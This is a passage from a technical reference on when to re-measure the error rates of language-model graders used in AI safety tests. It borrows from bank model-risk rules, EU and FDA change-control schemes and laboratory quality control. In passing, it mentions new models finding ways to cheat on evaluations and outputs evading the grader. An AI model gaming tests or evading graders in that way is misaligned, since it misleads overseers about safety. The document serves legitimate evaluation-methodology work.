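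How thoroughly a bank checks a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio involved. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

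A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but can use it before validation if there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 guidance had a similar exception when validation wasn't feasible, such as when the bank had too little data.

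The 2026 guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore has no rule about when a US bank should revalidate a language model that grades its chatbot's answers. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that they have done so, and they haven't said what they will ask.

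Bank supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It rates risk by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

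The OCC's framework imposes no requirements on banks. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks may reassess each use of AI when a material change occurs. They may also adjust how often they validate a system based on how quickly it changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model. Many hosted graders have all three features, but the summary gives no interval for checking such systems.

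### Tiers and gradual change in the UK

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, published *SS1/23* in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whoever built it.

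The US definitions require a model's output to be a quantitative estimate, but the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* also allow qualitative output, so a label such as "violating" could qualify. Each firm sorts its models into tiers by materiality and complexity. A model can count as more complex if it is hard to interpret or uses unstructured data, and both are true of most language-model graders.

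The tier determines how often the firm monitors and revalidates the model. Revalidation is usually less detailed than the original validation and is meant to determine whether the earlier findings still hold or the firm needs to repeat some of the work. An independent reviewer also reassesses the tier at each revalidation. Otherwise, a model that began as a minor tool could stay in a low tier after the firm had come to depend on it.

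Firms have to write down in advance how they will judge whether a change is material. For models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, which the PRA calls dynamic models, it expects firms to test for material changes that build up over time and to compare the output before and after recalibration with actual outcomes. Weekly updates to a fraud model, for example, could each be too small to matter but add up to a material change. To notice this, the firm has to compare the current version with the one it last validated, not with last week's.

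The PRA (2026) amended SS1/23 in April 2026 as part of a package of changes it described as low-impact. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), which finalised the package, firms with approved internal models now also assess against SS1/23 how they manage their stress-test models. Unlike the US, the UK has not excluded generative AI from its model risk guidance. In October 2025 the PRA (2025) met 21 firms to discuss how to apply the existing principles to AI and machine learning.

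| | US, 2011 guidance | US, 2026 guidance | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | The bank decides | Frequency depends on the tier |
| Material change | Validate before use | No separate rule | Test and validate, using criteria the firm has set |
| Human overrides | Track and analyse | Not mentioned | Analyse |
| Old and new versions | Test both against outcomes | Not mentioned | Test both against outcomes |
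| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Covered if it meets the definition of a model |

### A fixed interval or the bank's own judgement

The US agencies justify the 2026 approach by pointing out that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so a practice that suits one bank may not suit another. The law firm Davis Polk describes the 2011 guidance as "widely viewed as overly prescriptive while lacking clarity in key areas". Some banks may also have read the guidance as stricter than it was, since the OCC clarified in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

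Regulators identified weak models of interest-rate risk as a key contributor to the bank stress of 2023. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, concludes from this that oversight should be proportionate to risk instead of a procedural exercise. The 2011 guidance, which expected a yearly review, was in force at the time, so that expectation wasn't enough to prevent the problem. But the episode doesn't show that banks would have done better by choosing their own schedule, because a bank that underestimates a risk may also underestimate how often it needs to check the model that measures it.

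The best argument for a fixed interval comes from the 2011 guidance. Federal Reserve and OCC officials warned that in good times, estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data may contain no examples of stress. A bank that relies on its own judgement is least likely to see a reason for a check at those times, but a yearly review takes place whether or not anyone is worried.

People also disagree about how much pressure supervisors should be able to put on banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. The request concerned supervision in general, but it matters for a rule based on judgement because such a rule depends on someone being able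 to object when a bank judges badly.

The case for a fixed interval is stronger for a hosted grader than for a model that a bank built itself, because a bank knows when its own staff change a model, while a provider can change a hosted grader without telling the tester. A year would be too long, though, because an alias such as OpenAI's chat-latest could point to several different models in that time while the tester relied on a single set of error rates. Judging materiality still helps testers decide how much work each check deserves.

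### Applying bank practice to graders

The PRA holds a bank's board and senior managers ultimately responsible for a model the bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal how it works. It also expects the bank to validate its own use of the model and to monitor its performance against the bank's own outcomes. Similarly, a provider's benchmark scores for a grader can't replace the tester's own measurement.

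In their 2011 guidance, regulators suggested that banks without access to a vendor's code rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the output changes. Testers can use both methods on a closed grader too. Eiras and colleagues in effect ran a sensitivity analysis when they rewrote responses as stories and news reports. The regulators also told banks to plan for the loss of a vendor's model, and testers whose graders run on GPT-4.1 now need such a plan.

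Materiality also applies to graders. A grader whose results support a decision to release a system deserves more frequent checks than one that feeds an internal dashboard. It also matters how far the grader's sensitivity can fall before the true rate reaches the limit, which depends on how far the result is from that limit. For the original grader in the 10,000-output example, with a limit of 1.5% and a corrected rate of 1.4%, the true rate would reach the limit if sensitivity fell to 0.84. If the corrected rate were 0.3%, sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.19.

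Override tracking takes little extra work when people already review the grader's flags, but the results are easy to misread. In the 10,000-output example, reviewers would reverse 98 of the 278 flags (35%) before the fine-tune and 98 of 218 (45%) afterwards. The rate rises because the grader misses more violations, so false alarms make up a larger share of its flags. Its specificity hasn't changed, so it is no worse at recognising acceptable outputs. The override rate would also have risen to 45% if the grader had stayed the same and the system had improved. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can't tell which of these happened.

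Parallel testing works for graders if the tester runs both versions on the same human-labelled outputs. A bank can often just check whether the new model predicts better, but the comparison is less simple for graders because a stricter one catches more violations and also raises more false alarms. A tester looking for individual violations to fix might prefer the stricter grader, but one who has to pay people to review every flag might not.

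The correction formula resembles what banks call a post-model adjustment, a change to a model's output that allows for the model's known weaknesses. The PRA expects banks to show decision-makers the results with and without such adjustments. If testers reported both the raw flagged rate and the corrected rate, readers could see how much of a safety result depended on the old error rates.

The largest difference is that banks often find out later whether a model was right. A trading loss is known the next day, and a borrower eventually repays or defaults. For forecasts that take years to test, the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures. A safety tester may never find out, because if a grader passes a harmful response in a test, the mistake stays hidden unless a person reads the response. User complaints and incident reports reveal some violations after release, but only those that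 somebody notices and reports.

Banks can't always check whether a model was right either. A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The closest match to a safety grader may be a system that looks for money laundering, because the cases are rare and a bank seldom learns about the ones it missed. In 2021, US regulators issued a separate statement on such systems that addressed how banks could update them rapidly. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies withdrew it in April without a replacement, so only the general guidance now applies.

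Benchmarking a grader against a second grader is a weak substitute for comparing its results with outcomes. The 2011 guidance treated a close match between two models as evidence in a model's favour, but warned banks against taking too much comfort from it. That warning is especially relevant to graders because they often make the same mistakes as each other.

When a bank couldn't compare a model's output with actual outcomes, Federal Reserve and OCC guidance called for more attention to the model's limitations and for senior managers to know about them when making decisions. The equivalent for a safety case is to tell the people deciding on a release which grader and tested system the error rates came from, when humans last labelled a fresh sample, and what has changed since.

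## Deciding which changes require which check

A test team that logs every change must still decide how to respond to each one. The team would soon run out of labellers if every edit required new human labels, but without any new labels its error rates would eventually stop applying to the current grader and tested system. Laboratories and banks agree in advance which events require a check. AI developers have begun to do the same for their models, but they rarely mention graders in their rules.

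### What AI rules require after a model changes

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires each developer to write a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, such as further training, new tools or a change in how products use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

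The Code also requires the developer to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, even if it has replaced the grader. The Code also calls for an update when new developments suggest that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". A developer that discovered its grader had missed many violations would probably have to act on that, but the Code doesn't require it to check for missed violations.

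Two other provisions offer less protection than they seem to. Developers must report how they scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. In the original 10,000-output example, the grader missed 20 violations, so five random outputs would include one of them only about 1% of the time. Developers must also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" based on, for example, time, training compute or user access. These lighter evaluations, which the Code says can be automated, don't have to meet its standards for rigour. The evaluations most likely to depend on a grader can therefore have the weakest requirements.

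A developer could close this gap without waiting for a new rule. The Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. One such condition could be that the grader's sensitivity falls below 0.80. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar list for OpenAI's models. Its account of how the company assesses risk mentions the "methodological robustness" of evaluations but doesn't discuss automated graders.

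In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI doesn't consider grader validation settled. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists how best to use and validate a language model as a grader among the field's open questions.

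The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race, and found that its evaluation would break if the provider retired the grader's model. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, asks for documented procedures for replacing a grader, which is close to asking for a revalidation trigger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance builds on the NIST draft, tells evaluators to use the same grader whenever they compare models or versions. The guidance doesn't explain what to do when that is impossible, and it excludes tests of safeguards.

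The EU Code, the international guidance and OpenAI's account of its risk assessment all lack a rule for when to measure a grader again. The need for such a rule is growing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If developers adopt that practice, they will write safety arguments more often, and many will probably rely on graded tests.

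### Four responses and a trigger table

The scheme below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. It gives a test team four possible responses to a change.

"Record only" means the team writes down what changed, when, and why the old error rates should still hold, and keeps using those rates.

"Re-score the anchor set" means checking the current grader on old labelled outputs, which can reveal only changes in the grader itself.

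"Label a fresh sample" means measuring both error rates on newly labelled outputs from the current tested system, flagged and unflagged.

"Repeat the full validation" means labelling a fresh sample that covers every category and attack in the test. At least two people label part of it independently, to check that they apply the rule the same way. The team also reviews the anchor set's labels, replaces both error rates and recalculates the tolerance.

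| Change | Error at risk | Default response | Evidence that would justify less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader version | Both error rates, often in opposite directions | Repeat the full validation | People have labelled every stored output on which the old and new verdicts differ, and both changes are within the tolerance |
| Grader prompt | Both error rates, even after a small rewording | Repeat the full validation | The same comparison of old and new verdicts |
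| Answer parser | Missed violations or false alarms, depending on how the parser treats unreadable answers | Re-score the anchor set | The new parser gives the same verdict on every stored grader answer |
| Labelling rule | Both error rates, because the reference labels are out of date | Repeat the full validation | The edit affects only one category, and people have relabelled it |
| Tested model | Both error rates, especially on new kinds of violation | Label a fresh sample | The provider confirms that only the model's name has changed |
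| Fine-tune | Mainly sensitivity, if violations take a new form or imitate the grader's style | Label a fresh sample | The grader was equally accurate on all types of output in the last sample, and people find no new types |
| System prompt | Both error rates, through tone, length or format | Label a fresh sample | Responses to the test prompts show no change in content or style |
| Input filter | Specificity, and sensitivity if the mix of violations changes | Label a fresh sample | The old labelled sample, run through the filter, still contains enough violations to measure sensitivity |
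| Output filter | Mainly sensitivity, because the remaining violations may be harder to recognise | Label a fresh sample | The same test with the old labelled sample |
| New language or task | Both error rates, and possibly the labelling rule | Repeat the full validation | People have already validated the grader on this task in this language, so a fresh sample is enough |

A team shouldn't use the size of an edit to decide which check to run. The International Network recommends numbering versions of an evaluation so that major numbers mark significant redesigns and the smallest increments mark bug fixes. This helps with record-keeping, but a parser fix that counts as the smallest increment can still change thousands of verdicts.

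### Evidence that needs few new labels

When only the grader has changed, the reference labels are still valid because they describe the outputs. The team can run the new version on stored outputs and compare its verdicts with the old version's. People then need to label only the outputs where the two versions disagree.

In the 10,000-output example, the stricter grader raised 484 flags instead of 278. If it flags everything the old version flagged, the two versions disagree on 206 outputs. Suppose people label those outputs and find 10 violations and 196 acceptable outputs. The new version then catches 10 more violations and raises 196 more false alarms. The team can learn how both error rates changed by labeling 206 outputs instead of all 10,000.

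The comparison carries any mistake in the old error rates over to the new ones, and it works only if the stored outputs still resemble what the tested system produces.

A parser is easier to check because it normally gives the same verdict for the same text. If the team stored the grader's full answers, it can run the new parser on all of them and look for changed verdicts.

The team can also re-estimate the grader's sensitivity without new labels when the change is a filter that only blocks responses. Such a filter doesn't create new violations, so the team can apply it to the old labelled sample and see which violations remain. Suppose that sample has 100 violations, 75 blatant and 25 subtle, and the new output filter removes 70 of the blatant ones. If the grader caught 98% of blatant violations and 66% of subtle ones, it would catch about 21 of the remaining 30. That gives a sensitivity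 of 0.71, the same as in the earlier filter example.

However, 30 violations give a much less certain estimate than 100. The shortcut also fails if the filter rewrites responses instead of blocking them, or if testers write new attacks to get past it.

When the system prompt changes, the team can send the same test prompts to the system before and after the edit and have someone compare the responses. The wording may differ regardless of the edit, because a model's outputs can vary between runs even at temperature 0, so the reviewer should look for differences in tone, format and the kind of help the system gives. An edit that updates a shop's opening hours will probably leave responses to harmful requests largely unchanged.

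There is no comparable shortcut for a new base model. CAISI advises evaluators to review transcripts when they test new models, because those models might find new ways to cheat, and the old labelled sample has no examples of those methods.

### Who has to show that a change is harmless

Under this proposal, the default response applies unless whoever wants to use a weaker one supplies the evidence in the last column of the table. The laboratory rule on new reagent lots assigns the burden of proof in the same way.

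The EU Code does something similar for models. A developer can skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the developer must have run capability benchmarks on the new model and found scores no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. These judgements must include a safety margin for measurement error.

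OpenAI describes a comparable practice for dangerous capabilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

The main objection to this burden of proof is that most small changes are harmless, so teams will spend time confirming the obvious. That is true of many system prompt edits, so the evidence required for them is a side-by-side reading rather than a labelled sample. The objection is weaker for grader prompts, because Zhang found that rewording alone could move the harmful rate by 20 percentage points.

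### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators can avoid arguing over each update by approving planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device can require another review. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the company doesn't have to submit it for another review.

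The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The company first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop, test and release each one, including the data it will use and the results that count as a pass. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated software detects at least as many fractures on a separate test set and raises no more false alarms. If an update fails that test, the company can't release it under the plan. To have the software look for tumours as well, the company would normally need a new review because the plan doesn't cover that use.

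A test team could write a similar plan for its grader. The plan might let the team switch to a newer model if a comparison of the two versions' verdicts shows that sensitivity falls by no more than 0.02 and specificity changes by no more than 0.001. The team would set those limits before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who wanted to use the new grader could see sensitivity fall by 0.04 and raise the limit to 0.05.

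Such a plan covers only changes the team chooses or knows about, so it doesn't help with silent changes by the provider. It also can't cover every change to the tested system, because a developer may not know in advance what kinds of violation the next model will produce.

### Adding up small changes

A team should compare each change with the configuration it last fully validated, as the PRA expects banks to do with models that update themselves. It can then apply the tolerance to the combined effect of all changes since that validation. After the fine-tune in the first example, the tolerance was a fall of about 0.10 in sensitivity. If the evidence for each "record only" decision rules out a fall of more than 0.02, five such decisions could add up to a fall of 0.10, and the team should label a fresh sample.

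Changes to a tested system often shift a grader's sensitivity in the same direction. If a developer keeps fixing the violations that the grader flags, the remaining violations will increasingly be ones it misses, which lowers its sensitivity. Five changes of 0.02 each in the same direction add up to 0.10, whereas in random directions some would cancel out and the total would typically be about 0.045.

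Specificity needs its own budget, which can be far smaller. With that example's 218 flags and a sensitivity of 0.90, the violation rate would reach the 1.5% limit if specificity rose from 0.99 to just 0.9916, because the correction formula would then subtract about 15 false alarms too many. No realistic sample could rule out such a small shift. The team can avoid this problem by having people review all 218 flags to count the false alarms exactly, which leaves only sensitivity uncertain.

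Some rules limit the buildup of small changes by time. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single step was large. A time limit is easy to apply, but it treats a month with one edit the same as a month with thirty. A budget limits the number of changes directly, though it works only if people declare them.

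If the team later finds a mistake in the original validation, every decision that relied on it becomes doubtful. Similarly, under the EU Code, when a model loses its status as a safe point of comparison, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. A test team can usually act faster by starting with the changes it recorded but did not check.

### Changes that affect several graders

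A company may use the same hosted model to detect harmful answers, unjustified refusals and cheating by agents. When the provider updates that model, the error rates measured for all three graders may no longer be accurate. Changing a shared parser or labelling rule can cause the same problem, and a change in the tested system affects every grader that reads its outputs.

The team therefore needs a register that lists each grader's model, prompt, parser, labelling rule and tested systems. When one of these changes, the team can look up every grader that depends on it. If a grader's model is also the output filter in a tested system, updating the model changes both the grader and the tested system, so both rows of the table apply.

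Checking several graders together can save labour. If three graders score the same chatbot's responses, a person can read each response once and label it under all three graders' rules. But a sample chosen to contain many harmful answers may have few unjustified refusals, so the team may need extra responses for some of the rules. If there isn't time to check every grader, the team should start with those that support release decisions, just as banks rank their models by materiality.

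### Who may waive a check

A team may have good reason to postpone a check, for instance when its only Swahili-speaking labeller is ill. The person who approves the delay shouldn't be responsible for meeting the release date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates similar roles at company level. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This arrangement may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

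A test team can use a simpler arrangement in which the person who runs the grader requests a waiver, the person responsible for the safety case decides, and someone outside both teams regularly reads all the waivers. Each waiver should cover one change and have an expiry date. Until people do the check, any published violation rate should come with a note that the grader's error rates were measured before the change.

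Teams will need fewer waivers if a trigger delays the safety claim instead of the change. A filter that removes harmful responses can protect users from its first day, even if the developer must wait two weeks to announce a new violation rate. Other rules still apply, such as the EU Code's requirement to finish a full assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines a Model Report.

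### Triggers that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a team makes 50 changes a year and labels a fresh sample after each one. In the Singapore study of programming feedback, labelling five sets took about 200 hours, or about 40 per set. At that rate, 50 samples would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If the evidence in the table justified only recording or re-scoring 40 of the changes, labelling samples for the other 10 would take 400 hours.

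People may also try to avoid a trigger that is too broad. If correcting a typo requires a week of labelling, an engineer may leave the correction out of the log, which makes the log unreliable. Or the engineer may save up a month of edits and declare them together, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the grader.

Narrow triggers for revalidation require fewer labels but let false results through. A team that checked its grader only when the grader changed would have missed the new output filter in the earlier example. A rule that required a check only when the grader's model name changed would also have missed OpenAI's September 2026 fix to the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images.

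A rough calculation can help a team decide where to set a trigger. If checking a fresh sample takes 40 hours, and a wrong conclusion would lead to 1,000 hours of repeated tests and corrections, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong conclusion is above 4%. If a wrong conclusion would support the release of a dangerous system, the harm would be much greater, and even a small chance of error justifies the check.

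### A new system prompt and a new filter in one week

On Monday, a developer edits a chatbot's system prompt to make it give more of its answers as stories. On Thursday, the developer adds the output filter that removes 140 of 150 blatant violations and none of the 50 subtle ones. One premise of the safety case is "fewer than 0.5%".

Suppose the story format lowers the grader's sensitivity to subtle violations from 0.66 to 0.40 but doesn't change its sensitivity to blatant ones. Its specificity stays at 0.99. The team doesn't know this yet.

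| | Violations in 10,000 outputs | Violations flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both changes | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| New system prompt only | 200 | 167 | 0.84 |
| New filter only | 60 | about 43 | 0.71 |
| Both changes | 60 | about 30 | 0.50 |

With both changes in place, the grader raises about 129 flags, 99 of them false alarms. Correcting that count with the old error rates gives a violation rate of 0.33%, but the true rate is 0.6%.

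A team that noticed only the filter might run its old labelled sample through that filter and find a sensitivity of 0.71. The corrected rate would then be 0.42%, which still wrongly supports the premise. The old sample contains no stories, so it can't show how the new system prompt affects the grader.

Adding the separate effects doesn't work either. The system prompt alone lowers sensitivity by about 0.06 and the filter alone by about 0.19, for a total of 0.25, but together they lower it by 0.40. The filter leaves mostly subtle violations, the ones the new format makes harder to catch. A team shouldn't rely on a shared budget when one change affects which violations occur and another affects how well the grader recognises them.

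Under the trigger table, the team draws a fresh sample for each change by default. One sample can cover both the new system prompt and the filter if the team collects responses written under the new prompt before the filter blocks any of them. Suppose people find 100 violations in that sample, 75 blatant and 25 subtle, and the grader flags 74 of the blatant ones and 10 of the subtle ones. The grader's sensitivity with the new system prompt, without the filter, is then 0.84.

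The team then runs the same responses through the filter, which removes 70 of the blatant violations. The grader had flagged 15 of the 30 remaining violations, so its sensitivity with both changes is 0.50. Correcting for that sensitivity gives a violation rate of 0.6%, so the premise of "fewer than 0.5%" does not hold.

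## How often to check when no change is known

A trigger works only when somebody notices a change and records it. Error rates can also change when nothing has been logged, so a test team needs a deadline for labeling a fresh sample even if nothing seems to have happened. US bank supervisors used to expect a review every year, and US laboratories verify their calibrations every six months. A test team can instead calculate an interval from the number of unreliable reports it could tolerate.

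### Changes that no trigger catches

Hosted models change without notice fairly often. Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability method to check 189 hosted models from 10 providers hourly for up to several months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a hosted grader has about a 19% chance of changing in any three months. Fireworks' 14 models averaged 2.2 suspected changes each per year, while OpenAI's 19 models showed none. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

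Providers can overlook changes too. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to monitor models from outside. A model name that always refers to the same weights doesn't protect a tester against such faults.

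Other changes are in the log but look harmless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a line added to its coding tool's system prompt to make answers shorter. Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem. After the release, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. A test team could make the same mistake by marking an edit "record only" on evidence that seemed good at the time, and a calendar check limits how long that mistake lasts.

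A grader's sensitivity can also change without any single event to record. The grader in an earlier example catches 95% of blatant violations and 45% of veiled ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 when 10% of violations are veiled. If the test draws its prompts from real users, and those users learn to disguise their requests, the veiled share might rise to 30% over five months. Sensitivity would then be 0.80, even though nobody had edited anything. An anchor set wouldn't show the drop, so the calendar check has to use a fresh sample.

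### From tolerable exposure to an interval

Suppose a team publishes four reports a month that rely on the same grader, and checks the grader every three months. It publishes 12 reports between checks. A change is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it happens halfway through and affects six reports before the next check.

That figure assumes that the check always detects the change. If each check detects it with probability 0.8, one change in five gets past the first check and affects another 12 reports. One in 25 gets past two checks, and so on. The average number of missed checks is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, which adds three reports and brings the total to nine. In general:

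average number of affected reports = reports per interval × (1/*p* − 1/2)

Here *p* is the probability that one check detects the change. A team can rearrange the formula to find how often to check. A team that can tolerate four affected reports on average would need to check about every five reports, or a little over five weeks apart. With the same detection probability, checking every six months would leave 18 reports affected, and checking yearly would leave 36.

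These averages are for a single change. At 0.86 changes a year, checking every three months would leave about eight of the year's 48 reports affected. That estimate is likely too high for changes in the grader, because many silent changes probably don't alter a grader's error rates, but it leaves out changes in the tested system.

### Parvin's method for laboratories

Laboratories used to follow a rule of thumb for how often to run quality control, such as once a day or once a shift. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality tools for laboratories, a model that Curtis Parvin published in 2008 let laboratories base the decision on patients instead.

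The usual measure of a control procedure was its chance of rejecting a faulty batch of results. That chance is the same whether the laboratory runs the procedure daily or weekly, so it can't help anyone choose between the two. Parvin's measure is the expected number of unreliable results that a laboratory reports because of an undetected fault. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2008), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, calculate it as:

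expected unreliable results = increase in the chance that a result is unreliable × average number of results reported during the fault

In *Frequency of QC Testing*, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams compare three laboratories whose analysers develop the same hidden fault midway between two checks. The fault makes 40% of results unreliable, and the next check detects it.

| Laboratory | Samples a day | Time between checks | Samples between checks | Unreliable results |
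|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 24 hours | 50 | about 10 |
| B | 300 | 24 hours | 300 | about 60 |
| C | 150 | 8 hours | 50 | about 10 |

Laboratories A and B both check once a day, but B produces six times as many unreliable results because it processes more samples between checks. The interval should therefore be based on the number of samples rather than hours. Similarly, a test team that doubles its output of reports should halve the time between checks of its grader.

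For a safety report, the first factor in Parvin's formula is the chance that the change in error rates overturns the report's conclusion. If a third of the team's reports have violation rates close enough to a limit for that to happen, about three of nine affected reports would have wrong conclusions.

Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin also find that faults of intermediate size do the most damage. A tiny fault makes few results unreliable, and the next check usually catches a huge one, but a fault in between can spoil results and escape several checks. In one of their examples, where a result counts as unreliable if it is off by more than 10%, the worst fault is a constant error of 4.7%. Laboratories can therefore plan for the worst case without knowing which fault will occur.

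More precise measurement can allow much longer intervals. In another of their examples, the laboratory wants to report fewer than one unreliable result on average, whatever the fault. Reducing the random variation in its two controls by about 15% lets it test 394 patients between checks instead of 57.

A laboratory can reduce the damage further by holding results back until the next control passes, which Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin call bracketing. A large fault then harms no patients because that control catches it before the results go out. A test team could do the same with reports that support a release decision, since a release is hard to undo, and publish routine reports straight away.

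Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, criticise Parvin's model for assuming that nothing else changes between a fault and its detection. The exposure formula for graders makes the same assumption, but a provider might update a grader twice between checks, and the second update could increase or partly cancel the error from the first. Schmidt and colleagues simulate repeated shifts and weigh false alarms against missed errors. A team with a record of how often its graders have changed could do the same.

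### Shorter intervals or larger samples

A team with a fixed labelling budget can run many small checks or a few large ones. Suppose it can label about 400 violations a year and wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. At each check, the team raises an alarm if the grader misses at least a set number of the labelled violations. The table uses exact binomial probabilities and assumes four reports a month.

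| Schedule | Violations per check | Misses that raise an alarm | Chance of detecting the fall | Average affected reports | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 7 | 50% | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Monthly, stricter alarm | 33 | 8 | 33% | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| Every three months | 100 | 16 | 87% | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Every six months | 200 | 28 | 99% | 12.3 | 0.09 |

When the team raises the alarm threshold so that monthly and three-monthly checks produce about the same number of false alarms, monthly checks leave ten reports affected and three-monthly checks fewer than eight. At the original threshold, monthly checks leave only six reports affected, even though each check misses half of all such falls, but they produce about three times as many false alarms as three-monthly checks.

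Frequent checks are better for detecting larger falls in sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 0.60, as it did after the fine-tune in the first example, even a check with 33 violations would almost always detect the fall. Monthly checks would then leave about two reports affected, compared with six for checks every three months.

Smaller falls are harder to detect. With 100 violations every three months, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would go undetected for about 22 reports on average. That delay does no harm if the tolerance is 0.10, because the fall doesn't overturn any conclusions, but it does harm if the tolerance is 0.04. A team should therefore first choose a sample large enough to give a check a good chance of detecting a fall only slightly larger than the tolerance, and then choose the interval.

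### False alarms from frequent testing

Re-scoring an anchor set needs no new human labels, so a team might do it every week. But if each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. The team would investigate an unchanged grader two or three times a year and might start ignoring the alarms.

When repeated tests share data, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than with independent tests, but still too high. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and tests for bias at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm in 23% of runs. The overlapping tests did so in 16.5% of runs, more than three times the intended rate.

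The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to make each test stricter. With 52 tests a year, a significance level of about 0.1% per test keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. However, each test then needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the team must decide in advance how many tests it will run.

People can also misuse repeated testing to get the result they want. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking their results for significance before deciding to collect more data. A test team has the opposite temptation. If a grader narrowly fails a check, the team may label another 50 outputs, and then another 50, until the grader passes.

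### Evidence as winnings from a bet

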